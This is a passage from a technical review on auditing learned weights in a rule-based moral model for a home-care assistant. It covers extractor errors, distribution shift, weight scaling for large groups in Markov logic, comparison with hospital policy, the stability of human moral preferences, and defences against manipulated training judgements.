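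4. Feed the clinicians' labels into the rules in place of the extractor's output. In the swapped model, the probability of telling the doctor about the heart medicine drops from 73 to 38 per cent at this step, although the complete model predicts people's answers perfectly. A large change in the verdicts means that the learner fitted the weights to predicates with other meanings.

5. Edit one fact in a conversation and rerun the extractor. If the patient's "please don't tell her" becomes "you can tell her", Consent should change and Harm should not.

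If the only fault is that two predicates have each other's names, the designer can exchange the names and leave the weights as they are. For any other fault, the designer has to correct the extractor and then refit the weights, because the old weights were fitted to the old predicates.

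## Testing the weights under changed conditions

Suppose the home-care model has passed every check so far on records from patients who live alone, and its operator now wants to use it in a care home with 50 residents. The extractor might misread the way people talk there. Familiar facts might occur in new combinations. One decision might affect many more people. Some situations might call for exceptions that never came up in training. Any of these changes could lead the assistant to tell a doctor something it should have kept secret, or to keep secret something it should have told. But the resulting errors have different causes and need different fixes, so the auditor has to test for each change separately.

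### Inputs the extractor misreads

Residents may speak through a transcription program that garbles the names of medicines, or nurses may type in shorthand. The facts and the correct verdicts stay the same, but the extractor reports the wrong predicates. Suppose it used to detect 80 per cent of serious dangers and now detects 50 per cent. With weights of 2 on Harm and 1 on Promise, and no consent, the model assigns a probability of 73 per cent to telling when the extractor reports danger and 27 per cent when it doesn't. For endangered patients who were promised silence, the average probability of telling drops from 64 to 50 per cent.

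To test for this, the auditor can rewrite the clinician-labelled conversations in the new style without changing the facts, then repeat the earlier checks of the extractor against the labels. If the labels still lead to the right verdicts, the weights are not causing the problem.

The designer has to improve the extractor, because editing a rule won't repair the fault. Lowering the weight on Promise would make the assistant disclose overlooked dangers more often, but also harmless secrets. While working on the extractor, the designer can add a rule that sends uncertain readings to a nurse.

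The extractor's design also matters. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (2025) compares extractors trained through the logic with a large general-purpose model prompted for the symbols. Adding 3 per cent random noise to the images in four datasets hurt the trained extractors more than the prompted model. The trained extractors had sometimes looked better on clean images, apparently because they had memorised quirks of the data. This favours prompting a language model for Harm and Consent without training it further, although noisy images are only a loose guide to garbled conversations.

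### A new mix of familiar facts

Overall accuracy is a poor test on a new mix of cases, because it can fall even when the model's formula is as good as before. In the hospital's survey, the majority verdict matched 88 per cent of people's answers about danger alone and 73 per cent about danger with a promise. If 80 per cent of the old cases involved danger alone and the rest also involved a promise, a model that always gave the majority verdict would match 85 per cent of answers. If the care home's cases had the reverse proportions, the same model would match 76 per cent. The auditor should therefore compare results within each combination of predicates.

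A real fault appears when the new mix separates facts that always went together in training, as Harm and Consent did in the assistant's records. The auditor can test for it by reversing the association, using one set of endangered patients who refuse disclosure and another of safe patients who agree to it. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) reports a test of this kind on neural networks, which were trained with particular tokens tied to particular roles in a rule and then tested with the roles swapped. Networks trained on a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed when the association in training was perfect. Networks trained on larger vocabularies passed however strong the association was, so varied training data can prevent this fault even in a model that has no written rules.

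The test cases also have to be separate from the training cases. *XLOG* (2026) describes a system that learned a rule for recognising when people are meeting. The standard dataset for this task contains duplicates. When the researchers split the data so that no duplicates appeared in both training and testing, the system still usually found the textbook rule, but that rule scored zero on the unfamiliar data. A hospital's records may contain many near-copies of the same conversation with a patient, so the auditor should keep all of a patient's records on the same side of the split.

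Changing one rule's weight is usually not enough here. Suppose training settled on 0.5 for Harm and 2 for Consent, and new judgements show that the two weights should be swapped. Raising Harm to 2 corrects the verdict for the patient with the heart medicine, who has not consented. But it also raises the probability for an endangered patient who has consented from 82 to 95 per cent, which no longer fits the old judgements. The designer also has to lower Consent to 0.5, and should get both values by refitting the model on the old and new cases together.

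### Exceptions absent from training

A resident might stop taking her medicine because she is afraid of the doctor, who has been threatening her. Harm and Promise would be true and Consent false, so the model would give a 73 per cent chance of telling that same doctor. The extractor would have all three predicates right, and the weights are right for ordinary cases, but the model has no term for the doctor's threats, which matter here.

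An auditor can look for such gaps by asking nurses, lawyers and patients to write pairs of cases that differ in one fact and deserve different verdicts. If the model returns the same probability for both, its vocabulary lacks that fact or no rule uses it. Morlat and colleagues provide a useful example. They started from dilemmas in which one option breaks exactly one moral rule, and designed their scenarios to draw a range of verdicts. But their participants judged what somebody else had done, and people might answer differently when asked what an assistant should do. The auditor should also keep whole kinds of exception out of training, such as every case involving a threatening doctor, because removing a few cases at random would leave similar ones in.

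A single edit works better for this change than for the others. The designer can replace "Harm → Tell" with "Harm and not Threatening doctor → Tell" and keep the weight of 2. The frightened resident's probability of Tell then falls to 27 per cent, and nothing changes for patients whose doctor is not a threat. The extractor needs to recognise the new predicate. The resident also still needs help, so a careful designer would add a rule for contacting someone else. Learning the exception from nurses' behaviour would require records in which a nurse had already faced such a case.

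### When more people are involved

A change in the number of people is harder to notice, because every symbol can be correct while the weights still mislead. The number of people or objects that the rules range over in a case is the domain size. Suppose each person whom disclosure would help adds 0.2 to the log-odds of telling, and a promise subtracts 2. If n people would benefit,

P(Tell) = σ( 0.2·n − 2 ).

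With five people, the log-odds are 1 − 2 = −1 and the probability is 27 per cent. With 50 people, they are 10 − 2 = 8 and the probability is 99.97 per cent. The promise now almost never outweighs the other consideration, where before it usually did, although no weight has changed and the extractor has identified every person correctly. The tipping point is ten people, a number that isn't in the list of weights. If the data only narrow the weight per person to between 0.15 and 0.25, the tipping point could be anywhere from 8 to about 13 people.

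The auditor can test for this by copying one case and changing only the number of people in it. For 1, 5, 20 and 50 people, the formula predicts that 14, 27, 88 and 99.97 per cent of respondents would reveal the secret. At 50 people, that leaves only three respondents in 10,000 who would keep it. If the hospital put the 50-person case to 100 respondents and 20 said "keep silent", simple addition would not describe how they judge.

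The designer can repair the formula by editing the one rule that counts people. The table shows four versions of that rule. All four give 27 per cent for a household of five in which everyone would benefit, and the promise always subtracts 2.

| What adds to the log-odds | 5 of 5 people benefit | 5 of 50 benefit | 50 of 50 benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 for each person | 27% | 27% | 99.97% |
| 1 × the share of people who benefit | 27% | 13% | 27% |
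| 0.56 × ln(1 + number of people) | 27% | 27% | 55% |
| 1 if anyone benefits | 27% | 27% | 27% |

The hospital can't tell which version is right from records of small households. For one person who would benefit, simple addition gives 14 per cent and the logarithm gives 17 per cent. For three people, they give 20 and 23 per cent. The hospital would need many judgements to detect differences that small. For 50 people, the two formulas are 45 points apart, so a few judgements about large groups would be far more informative than thousands about small ones.

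### Large groups in Markov logic

Researchers have studied this problem most closely in Markov logic, where each instance of a rule adds the rule's weight again. Mittal and colleagues note that weights learned on small groups therefore tend to produce extreme probabilities on large ones. To correct this, they count, for each predicate in a rule, how many instances of the rule affect any one instance of that predicate, and divide the rule's weight by the largest count. If a rule connects one decision to each of n people, its weight becomes w/n. A weight of 1 then adds 0.2 per person in a household of five and 0.02 per person in a home of 50, as in the second row of the table.

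They tested the remedy on artificial social networks in which friends tend to have similar smoking habits. They trained on networks of 20 to 100 people and tested on networks of 50 to 1,000. All the methods did equally well on small networks. On larger ones, accuracy dropped sharply for ordinary Markov logic and for an earlier method that learns from several datasets how weights should vary with size. It dropped much less for the scaled version.

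The design of these networks suits scaling. The researchers generate them so that an average person has about 16 friends in a network of 100 and about 120 in a network of 1,000. Most of the extra friends belong to other groups, whose habits are not evidence of that person's, so adding up friends exaggerates the evidence. An extra person in danger, however, is a further reason to act.

Scaling can also fail, as Weitkämper (2021) shows in *Scaling the weight parameters in Markov logic networks and relational logistic regression models*. One of the paper's examples has the form "if there is an emergency, contact relative x". The rule connects the emergency to every relative, so without scaling, each added relative makes an emergency less probable. With a weight of 2 and nothing else known, the probability of an emergency is 36 per cent with one relative, 6 per cent with five and 0.3 per cent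 with ten. Dividing the weight by the number of relatives keeps this probability from approaching zero, but it weakens the advice, because each relative is connected only to the emergency. When there is an emergency, the probability of contacting a given relative drops from 88 per cent with one relative to 60 per cent with five and 51 per cent with 50. Weitkämper proves that, with or without scaling, the overall probability of contacting a given relative tends to one half as the number of relatives grows, whatever the weight.

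That paper solves the problem with a directed model, in which influence runs only from the conditions to the conclusion. Each weight then needs only one scaling factor, the number of people who are relevant to that conclusion. Weitkämper proves that the probabilities in large groups then do depend on the weights, and gives a procedure for calculating them. The home-care formula is already directed if the designer treats the extractor's predicates as fixed inputs. Scaling its weights makes the result depend on the share of people instead of the number.

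However, Markov logic can describe mutual influence that the directed models Koponen studies cannot. *Domain Size Asymptotics for Markov Logic Networks* (Koponen, 2025, revised in October 2026) gives the example of flu, where each person's chance of being ill depends on who else is ill. But a Markov logic weight learned on a small group can have a different effect in a large one. One example is the rule that nobody shares a secret with more than one other person. In a group of fixed size, raising the weight enough makes it almost certain that everyone obeys. If the group grows while the weight stays the same, somebody will almost certainly break the rule, because there are more opportunities to do so. Weights do extrapolate well in some simple cases. If the rules concern only a single property of individuals, the weights determine what happens in large groups, and an auditor can work it out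 with little computation.

*Random Coloured Digraphs Defined by a Markov Logic Network* (Tousinejad and Koponen, 2026) shows that a small change in one weight can change the outcome for a very large group. Its models have one property of individuals, one relation between pairs, and rules about pairs. Suppose such a model covers which residents consent to disclosure and who talks to whom, and slightly favours pairs who agree. If it gives the same weight to two residents who consent as to two who refuse, then in a very large group either everybody consents or nobody does, with a probability of one half each. If the weight for two refusals is lower by any amount, the probability that everybody consents tends to 1 as the group grows.

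This happens because ten people form 100 ordered pairs, counting each person paired with themselves, while 100 people form 10,000. A difference of 0.001 between the two weights therefore makes universal consent 1.1 times as likely as universal refusal among ten people, and about 22,000 times as likely among 100. Other tiny changes produce models in which the probabilities of some statements do not converge as the group grows, but Tousinejad and Koponen give an efficient procedure for determining from the weights which kind of behaviour a model will have.

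They also prove that dividing the weights by the number of people removes this sensitivity, but that in the limit of infinitely many people, the weights no longer affect the probability of any statement built from the model's predicates with words like "every", "some" and "not", such as "some resident consents". The weights may still affect the proportion of residents who consent, because such statements can't express proportions.

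These results are a strong reason not to let a model infer many people's properties at once if its weights came from small groups. They are less worrying for a single decision with fixed inputs, because in the formula with 0.2 per person, an error of 0.001 in the weight changes the log-odds by only 0.1 with 100 people.

### Whether adding people up is a fault

Weitkämper argues that the choice between numbers and shares depends on the question a model has to answer. The share of good lessons matters when judging how effective a pupil's teaching has been, but the number matters when judging whether the pupil has learned to read, because enough good lessons will eventually teach the pupil to read. One model can use both. For example, the pollution of a lake might depend on the share of its tributaries that are polluted and on the number of people who dump waste in it.

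In the care home, the number of people in danger is a better measure than their share of the residents. Five endangered residents don't matter less because they have 45 safe neighbours, yet in the second row of the table the probability of telling falls from 27 to 13 per cent for that reason. Here, a technique that makes Markov logic more stable would build in a moral judgement that few people would defend. Shares make more sense for questions such as whether the residents as a group accept a new policy on sharing information. They are also useful when the assistant hears from only a sample of residents. If four of the ten it has spoken to are at risk, a raw count of four understates the danger to all 50.

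Simple addition is also a moral position, because it implies that enough small benefits always outweigh a promise. The formula favours telling once more than ten people would gain, however little each gains. Someone who thinks only serious danger can justify breaking a confidence would reject this. The designer could respond by counting only people at risk of serious harm, or by capping the total for minor benefits below the weight of the promise. A defender of addition can reply that under a cap the hundredth person adds nothing to the total, which is hard to justify if that person's life is at stake.

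Human judgements can show how people respond to numbers, but raters may not picture the difference between 20 people and 50, so their answers aren't enough to decide how much the difference should count. Addition is a fault if it is used only because the software adds by default and nobody considered large groups. If the hospital chose it, the documentation should record that choice, the tipping point, and the largest group tested.

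### Rules and neural networks on shifted data

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that written rules often help under shift, but the benefit depends on the task and on the extractor. *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?* (Chen, Vergari and Zhao, 2026) tested changes in the number of objects in an image while keeping the rule the same. A vision-language model was fine-tuned on images with three objects and tested on images with five and seven. In the rule-based version, the same model only identified the objects, and a logic circuit applied the correct rule. One task was to say whether a row of handwritten ones and zeros contained an odd number of ones, and another was to say whether all objects of the same shape had the same colour.

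| Task | System | 3 objects | 5 objects | 7 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd number of ones | Fine-tuned on answers | 100% | 47% | 52% |
| Odd number of ones | Rules | 97% | 73% | 60% |
| Odd number of ones | Rules, with fine-tuned extractor | 100% | 91% | 84% |
| Same shape, same colour | Fine-tuned on answers | 100% | 64% | 58% |
| Same shape, same colour | Rules | 96% | 90% | 92% |
| Same shape, same colour | Rules, with fine-tuned extractor | 100% | 99% | 97% |

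The neural model had evidently not learned the rule, despite its nearly perfect training results. But the rules' score of 60 per cent on seven digits is also poor, since guessing would get about half the answers right. The circuit made no errors, but the extractor read the digits correctly in only 49 per cent of those images. Some of its errors cancelled out, because misreading two digits leaves the answer unchanged. Training the extractor on labelled images of three objects helped with larger images too. Chen and colleagues supplied the correct rules instead of learning weights, so the experiment doesn't show that learned weights carry over to larger groups.

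*On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms* (Richards, Yaros and colleagues, 2025) compares neural networks, on clean and distorted images, with systems that have the same image-processing layers but a logic program on top. When counting the threes and fours among five handwritten digits, both kinds of system were about 98 per cent accurate on clean images. Under distortions such as fog and blur, the neural network lost 28 per cent of its accuracy and the rule-based systems lost 13 to 15 per cent. On everyday photographs, where the rules used concepts such as "has wheels", the neural network was more accurate on both clean images (77 per cent against about 71) and distorted ones (about 62 per cent against 55 to 58). On distorted pictures of leaves, the best of three rule-based versions was 61.6 per cent accurate, compared with 60.2 per cent for the neural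 network, and the other two were less accurate than the neural network.

A moral model may gain less from its rules than the digit experiments suggest. Counting digits follows an exact rule, but a conversation often leaves Harm and Consent unclear, just as a photograph of a plane in flight may not show its wheels.

A smaller drop under shift also doesn't mean better performance. *Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems* (Bansal, Kurniawan and Frermann, 2025) tested five open language models, with and without an external logic solver, on 81 logic problems and on altered versions of them. Wu and colleagues had earlier made these versions by swapping key nouns for implausible ones without changing the logic. With the solver, no model lost more than five percentage points. Yet on the altered problems, every model was more accurate when it reasoned step by step in words.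 Llama 3.1, for example, fell from 93 to 73 per cent in words, and from 60 to 56 per cent with the solver. The language models often failed to translate the problems properly into logic, which gave the solver faulty input. *Position* (2026), which argues for symbolic solvers, reports that a system with such a solver never violated its constraints on harder problems, while purely neural solvers often did. This finding has a related limit, because an answer can satisfy every constraint and still be wrong if the system has misread the problem.

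The closest experiment to learned rule weights is in *Neurosymbolic Imitation Learning with Human Guidance* by Prabhakar, Balaji and colleagues (2026). They wrote rules for three Atari games by hand and learned the rules' weights by gradient descent from recordings of one human player. For Seaquest, they trained on scenes with either at most one or at most two objects of each type, then tested on the full game. Neural networks scored below 200 in both conditions. The rule-based systems improved considerably when the training scenes had up to two objects of each type, so their advantage also depended on varied data.

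Gradient descent can still give weight to the wrong written rules. On the game Asterix, the basic rule-based system got worse as it received more training data, which the researchers attribute to weights that fitted accidental patterns in the player's moves. A version that also learned where the player was looking did not get worse. On the game Freeway, the basic system scored 24.6, below all the neural networks, which scored 27.5 to 29.7. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) argues more generally that the benefit of rules depends on whether their knowledge is still valid in the new setting.

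None of these comparisons used moral judgements. Two studies that did use moral data examined neural models. *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models* (2025) examines why language models have difficulty generalising when predicting which moral concern a situation raises. *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) describes a small neural network trained on three million dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. Its inputs include the number of people on each side, and it predicts 77 per cent of choices correctly, but the researchers report no comparison with a rule-based model on unfamiliar group sizes. Researchers could use such data to test this directly by training a neural model and a rule-based model on dilemmas with one or two people on each side, then comparing how well they predict people's choices when there are five.

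## Comparing the weights with the norms that were intended

Even if the home-care model passes every test so far, its weights of 2 on Harm, 1 on Promise and 0.5 on Consent only summarise what 100 people said. The hospital may have intended the assistant to follow different norms. For example, the hospital's confidentiality policy might require the assistant to report every serious danger, whatever it has promised, and to keep everything else secret unless the patient agrees.

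A summary of judgements can depart from such a policy because the raters share a bias, such as the feeling that disclosure is rude. Careless answers also change the weights. If one answer in five is a random click, the share of people who say "tell" for danger alone drops from 88 to 80 per cent, and a weight fitted to that case falls from 2 to 1.4, although the raters care about danger as much as before. Raters also disagree with each other, so if 73 per cent would report a dangerous secret despite a promise, it may be that 73 in every 100 would always report it and the other 27 never would. The policy gives one answer for that case, but an assistant that acted at random with the learned probabilities would keep 27 per cent of those secrets.

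### Verdicts, priorities and reasons

A model can match a norm's verdicts but rank the considerations differently. In the hospital's four survey cases, weights of 2, 1 and 0.5 give the same majority verdicts as weights of 2, 1 and 3, because nobody judged a case with both a promise and consent. Consent, the third weight, is the least important consideration in the first set and the most important in the second.

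Two assistants can also rank the rules in the same order and reach different verdicts. Suppose the assistants at two hospitals both rank Promise above Harm and Harm above Consent, one with weights of 3, 2 and 0.5 and the other with 3, 2.5 and 1. If an endangered patient agrees to disclosure after being promised secrecy, the reasons for telling the doctor add up to 2.5 for the first assistant and 3.5 for the second. Promise has a weight of 3 in both, so only the second assistant tells the doctor.

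Reasons are harder to compare, because people can give a consideration the same weight on different grounds. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the American public about who should receive a kidney. Some counted past drinking against a patient because it suggested that the patient would not look after the new kidney, and others because they held patients responsible for what they had done. If a patient has been sober for ten years, the first group has little reason to worry about the kidney, but the second may still object. A survey without recovered drinkers could produce the same weight for both groups, and a hospital that forbids punishing patients for their past could not tell whether using that weight would break its policy.

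### Planting known weights

An auditor can begin by testing whether the whole procedure recovers known weights. The auditor chooses weights, uses them to generate synthetic answers to the real survey cases, with the real number of raters, and fits the model to those answers. The test should include the extractor. To do this, the auditor can generate the answers from clinicians' labels but fit the model using the extractor's predicates. If a chosen weight of 2 is then estimated as 1.1, the gap shows the kind of extractor error described earlier.

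Planting a norm that the model cannot express would also be useful. Suppose Harm weighs 2, Promise weighs 1, and Consent cancels the promise without being a reason to tell. The auditor generates equal numbers of answers for five cases: Harm, Promise, Consent, Harm with Promise, and Promise with Consent. With plenty of data, the additive formula returns weights of about 1.8 for Harm, 0.7 for Promise and 0.35 for Consent. A committee would find nothing odd in these weights, although Consent should have no weight of its own and Promise's weight is nearly a third too low. Comparing predictions with answers reveals the mistake, since the model predicts 59 per cent "tell" for Consent alone, where the planted norm gives 50.

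Recovering the planted weights from the synthetic answers shows that the method can find weights of that kind. Because the auditor wrote the rule that produced those answers, the test can't show that people's judgements come from such weights.

### Contrast cases

The next test uses cases that differ in one consideration and takes the correct verdicts from the norm instead of from raters. Its value is clearest where the right rule is known, as in an experiment that Bench-Capon published in 1993 and that Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021) revisit in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*. Neural networks learned to decide who was entitled to an invented benefit for pensioners visiting a spouse in hospital. A claimant had to meet six conditions. The networks were more than 98 per cent accurate but failed to learn two of the conditions. One was pension age, which differed for men and women.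 The other was distance from the hospital, which had opposite effects for in-patients and out-patients.

High accuracy was possible because the ineligible claimants in the data failed about four conditions each. A network that had learned only four of the six conditions could classify 98.95 per cent of cases correctly. To show whether a network has learned a particular condition, a test case has to satisfy all the others. When Bench-Capon retrained the networks on adjusted data, they learned the conditions better but still imperfectly, and their overall accuracy was similar.

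Steging and colleagues also build such test sets for a real law, the Dutch rules on when somebody must repair damage they have caused. Ten yes-or-no facts give 1,024 possible cases, and the duty to repair arises in 112 of them. A model that always answered "no" would therefore score 89 per cent on the full set. One test set isolates whether the act can be attributed to the person. The duty arises in 87.5 per cent of its 128 cases, so a model that always answered "yes" would get that score. An auditor should therefore work out what a constant answer would score on each contrast set before judging a model's result.

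For the home-care policy, one pair of contrast cases would be a dangerous secret with and without a promise to keep it. The policy requires disclosure in both cases. The model also favours disclosure in both, but the promise lowers its probability from 88 to 73 per cent, even though the policy gives the promise no role. Contrast cases can reveal only the differences that somebody thought to test. They also take the norm as given, so they can't show whether the policy itself is good.

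### Writing the priorities down first

Those responsible for the assistant should state their priorities before they see the fitted weights, because afterwards it is too easy to find reasons for whatever numbers appear. Participants in the study by Wojtowicz and colleagues showed a similar bias when they preferred profiles containing their own feedback even where it had not improved accuracy.

A committee probably can't supply numerical weights directly. In the kidney interviews, Keswani and colleagues showed participants five descriptions of how a person might decide. Many said the closest to their own thinking was giving each feature a weight and adding up the results, but they could say only which features mattered more, not by how much. It is better to ask the committee to rank the considerations, list exceptions, and judge cases near the point where one consideration should start to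 outweigh another.

The form's wording also matters, because many interviewees confused how they decided with the policy they would recommend. A member of the hospital's committee might keep a friend's dangerous secret and still want the assistant to report it, so the form should ask what the assistant should do.

If the written priorities and the fitted weights differ, the comparison doesn't show which of them to change. Raters may have noticed something the committee overlooked, or the committee may have good reasons to overrule them. If the two agree, that may be because the same prejudice influenced both.

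### Editing a weight

An auditor can also predict how changing a weight will affect the assistant's decisions, but must make the prediction before changing the weight and checking the result. If the weight on Promise goes up from 1 to 3, the probability of telling a secret that someone promised to keep should drop from 73 to 27 per cent if the secret is dangerous, and from 27 to 5 per cent if it is harmless. If nobody made a promise, the probability should stay the same.

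If the formula's output changes but the assistant's behavior doesn't, something else is determining that behavior. The language model that writes the assistant's replies might read the conversation and mention the danger to the doctor anyway. A successful edit shows that the weight controls the decision, but it doesn't show whether the old or new value is right. The edit would succeed even if the extractor were marking distress as Harm, because the arithmetic is the same whatever the predicate refers to.

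### How steady people's moral choices are

All four tests treat the norm, or the judgements, as fixed. To find out whether moral choices are stable, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people to choose between two kidney patients at a time in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs, six of which were repeated in every session in a different layout. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a larger survey of the same kind, with three to five sessions. The table shows how often people departed from their own most frequent choice.

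| Study | People analysed | Easy pairs | Harder pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boerstler and colleagues, first study | 19 | 1% or less | 5–10% |
| Boerstler and colleagues, second study | 52 | 1% or less | 12–14% |
| Keswani and colleagues, survey | 404 | 6–20% across all six repeated pairs | |

In the second of the smaller studies, only five of the 52 people gave the same answer every time to all six pairs. Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause of the inconsistency. On the harder pairs, people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, and they wavered most between patients whom their own fitted weights rated about equal. The Bradley-Terry formula predicts this. Under the formula, someone whose weights favour one patient by 1.8 points chooses that patient 86 per cent of the time, so people could answer this inconsistently even if their weights never changed.

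Boerstler and colleagues therefore looked for changes in the weights themselves. They fitted a separate model to each session and checked how often two models of the same person predicted the same choice, across every possible pair of patients. With logistic regression, the models in the second study agreed 82.7 per cent of the time on average. The researchers also ran a version of the planting test, generating answers that always followed one fixed ranking of the features. Session models fitted to those answers agreed 89.3 per cent of the time, so more than half of the disagreement between a person's session models could come from fitting a model to 60 answers.

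"Learning Auditable Moral Rule Weights with Differentiable Logic" interprets the remaining gap of about seven points as evidence that people changed how they decided. The gap is suggestive, but random wavering in close calls would also lower agreement, and the planted rule had no such wavering. Models of different people agreed 77.7 per cent of the time, which makes people look barely more consistent with themselves than with strangers. That comparison is uneven, though, because the models of different people used all of each person's sessions, while the models of the same person used one session each.

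The larger survey gives better evidence of change. Keswani and colleagues found that session models agreed less the further apart the sessions were, although the correlation was weak (−0.12). They divided participants at the median, once by how steady their answers were and once by how steady their session models were. A neural model fitted to each person had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people in the less steady half on both measures than for the 147 in the steadier half on both. In three of four comparisons, its errors for the less steady group also increased as more time passed after training.

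Participants with steadier answers tended to rely more and more on the feature they cared about most. They may have been tired, in which case a designer should prefer their early answers. Or they may have been working out what they thought, in which case the later answers are better. As Keswani and colleagues acknowledge, a record of choices can't show which explanation is right, because it contains no reasons. The survey also covers days rather than years. Only 404 of the 1,410 participants gave valid answers in at least three sessions, so the results describe unusually persistent volunteers.

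People who finished all five sessions also rated how much each feature had influenced them. The ratings of those with the steadiest answers differed most from the fitted importances, apparently because these people used few features but said that many had mattered. The difference between groups was only borderline significant, but a hospital still shouldn't assume that its most consistent committee members will describe their own judgements best.

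In the interviews, four of the 20 participants revised an opinion as they talked, and six expressed uncertainty about their judgements. One participant had said that a patient's future working hours shouldn't matter, then found them hard to ignore because they seemed to indicate quality of life. This change looks more like reflection than noise, and a designer who averaged the two opinions would lose the improvement.

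### Principles that teaching cannot overwrite

People can also deliberately manipulate learned weights. If 30 of the hospital's 100 raters answered "keep silent" to every dangerous case, the share saying "tell" for danger alone would fall from 88 to 62 per cent, and the weight fitted to that case would fall from 2 to about 0.5.

Olson (2022), in *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics*, argues that any system that learns its norms entirely from data can reach the right moral view only by luck, because it would have adopted the opposite view from the opposite data. Olson proposes fixing a few moral principles in advance and letting the system learn conventions, such as what to wear to a meeting, from the people around it.

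Olson and Forbus (2023), in *Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms*, built a system that collects evidence about whether an act is obligatory, optional or impermissible. It normally adopts the view that the evidence supports, but first it checks whether the act falls under one of five fixed principles. Four of them forbid harming others, treating them unfairly, limiting their freedom and blocking their access to resources, and the fifth requires helping. If a chain of background facts connects the act to a principle, the principle overrides the evidence. For example, kicking a dog is a kind of harm, so the system keeps rejecting it no matter how often people recommend it.

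The researchers tested the system on 109 acts from psychological studies of how people tell moral rules from conventions. They reversed the lessons, teaching it, for example, that hitting people was obligatory. The table shows how often the system judged correctly afterwards. For conventions, the correct response was to adopt the reversed lesson.

| Type of norm | Without fixed principles | With fixed principles |
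|---|---|---|
| Moral prohibitions | 0 of 27 | 27 of 27 |
| Moral obligations | 0 of 7 | 1 of 7 |
| Conventions | 75 of 75 | 74 of 75 |

Obligations did badly because a duty to help doesn't imply a duty to help in any particular way, so the principle gave the system no grounds for rejecting the lesson that sharing is wrong. A ban on harm, by contrast, covers every kind of harm. Likewise, in the home-care policy, a fixed ban on revealing harmless secrets would protect patients against bad training data better than a general duty to look after them, which leaves open whom to tell and when. The hospital would have to write that duty as a specific requirement to report serious danger to the doctor.

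The perfect score on prohibitions is partly due to the set-up. Where the original studies disagreed about whether an act was immoral or merely unconventional, Olson and Forbus chose the label that fitted their principles. They also added missing concepts to the system's knowledge by hand. The system made its one error on conventions because its connections were too loose, so it linked talking back to a teacher with harm and rejected it.

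The system has no weights, so the experiment doesn't test how fixed principles and learned weights work together. In a Markov logic model, a fixed principle would be a rule with infinite weight, and two such rules can conflict. Olson and Forbus give the example of a surgeon who must cut a patient to cure them, and they welcome the contradiction as a sign of a real dilemma. Deciding what the surgeon should do still requires ranking the rules or giving them weights.

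### Separate weights for separate groups

One set of weights can misrepresent everybody if the raters belong to groups with different values. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) proposes learning the distribution of preferences in a survey and drawing from it at random each time the exchange matches donors with patients, so that every view has some influence. Random selection is easier to defend for kidneys, where both patients have a claim, than for dangerous secrets, where a patient's safety would depend on whose opinion was drawn.

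Other researchers learn weights for each person or group and keep them apart. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the value systems of agents with preference-based and inverse reinforcement learning*, do this for individuals in two simulated settings, and note that learning is harder when values are correlated, as with Harm and Consent. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, look for groups. They assume that everyone roughly agrees on what each value means and that groups differ in how much it counts. For two values, a group's score for a course of action is

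score = w₁ · (fit with value 1) + w₂ · (fit with value 2), where w₁ + w₂ = 1.

Each simulated person compares courses of action once for each value and once overall. The comparisons for each value help determine what that value means, so the learner doesn't have to infer it from overall preferences. The learner then alternates between assigning people to the group that fits them best and adjusting the weights.

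The experiments test whether the learner can recover weights that the researchers planted. In a firefighting simulation with five planted sets of weights, the learner found four groups in eight of ten runs and five in the other two. It still predicted about 97 per cent of people's overall preferences. In a driving simulation with 14 planted sets, it found between four and six groups and predicted about 91 per cent. Some merging is intended, since the method rewards groups that differ clearly, and people with slightly different weights often want the same thing. But the method could also merge a small group with unusual priorities into a larger one with little loss of overall accuracy, so an auditor should check predictions for the smallest groups separately.

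The assumption of shared meanings may fail in a hospital. If nurses count distress as harm and doctors don't, the learner could treat a disagreement about what harm means as a disagreement about how much it matters. Even if the learner recovers the groups perfectly, the data can't determine whose weights the assistant should use for a patient whose family, nurse and doctor belong to different groups, so the hospital would have to decide.

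### Whether judgements or deliberation should set the weights

The case for learning weights from judgements is that people value things they can't quantify. Most of the kidney interviewees could rank their considerations, but none of the rankings was enough to run a formula. Their choices contain some of the missing information. A survey can also include hundreds of people who will live with the system, whereas a committee may be eight people with similar careers.

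However, widespread agreement doesn't make a judgement right, and the data are least reliable for the cases that matter most. People rarely waver on easy cases, but these reveal little about the weights because many different weights give the same answer. Close cases are more informative, as Boerstler and colleagues point out, but people change their minds about them more often. A hospital that wants to know exactly how much a promise should count therefore has to rely on its raters' least stable judgements.

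Fixing the weights by deliberation is also open to an objection that Olson raises against fixed principles, that whoever writes them into the system gains a higher status than the people who supply the data. Olson replies that very abstract principles depend less on any one society's outlook. That may be true of "do not harm people", but it doesn't help much with weights. Nearly everyone agrees that harm is bad and that promises matter, but people disagree about how much danger justifies breaking a promise, and no principle abstract enough to be uncontroversial will settle that.

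The two approaches can be combined. Cousins and colleagues fix a few requirements in advance, for example that the order in which two patients appear must not affect the choice, and learn the rest from each person's decisions. A hospital that already has a written policy could go further by setting the weights itself and using the judgements only to find conflicts. Where no policy exists, the learned weights are a reasonable first draft, provided someone with the authority to adopt them examines and adopts them.

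Under the policy at the start of this section, the committee would give Promise no weight in dangerous cases. The raters disagree, since 88 would report a danger but only 73 would do so after a promise. The committee should ask the other 15 why. If they say that breaking a promise feels impolite, the committee can keep its policy. If they say that patients who feel betrayed will stop mentioning their symptoms, they have found a danger that the policy doesn't account for, and it may be better to stop the assistant from promising secrecy.

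## Using audited weights to train or steer an AI system

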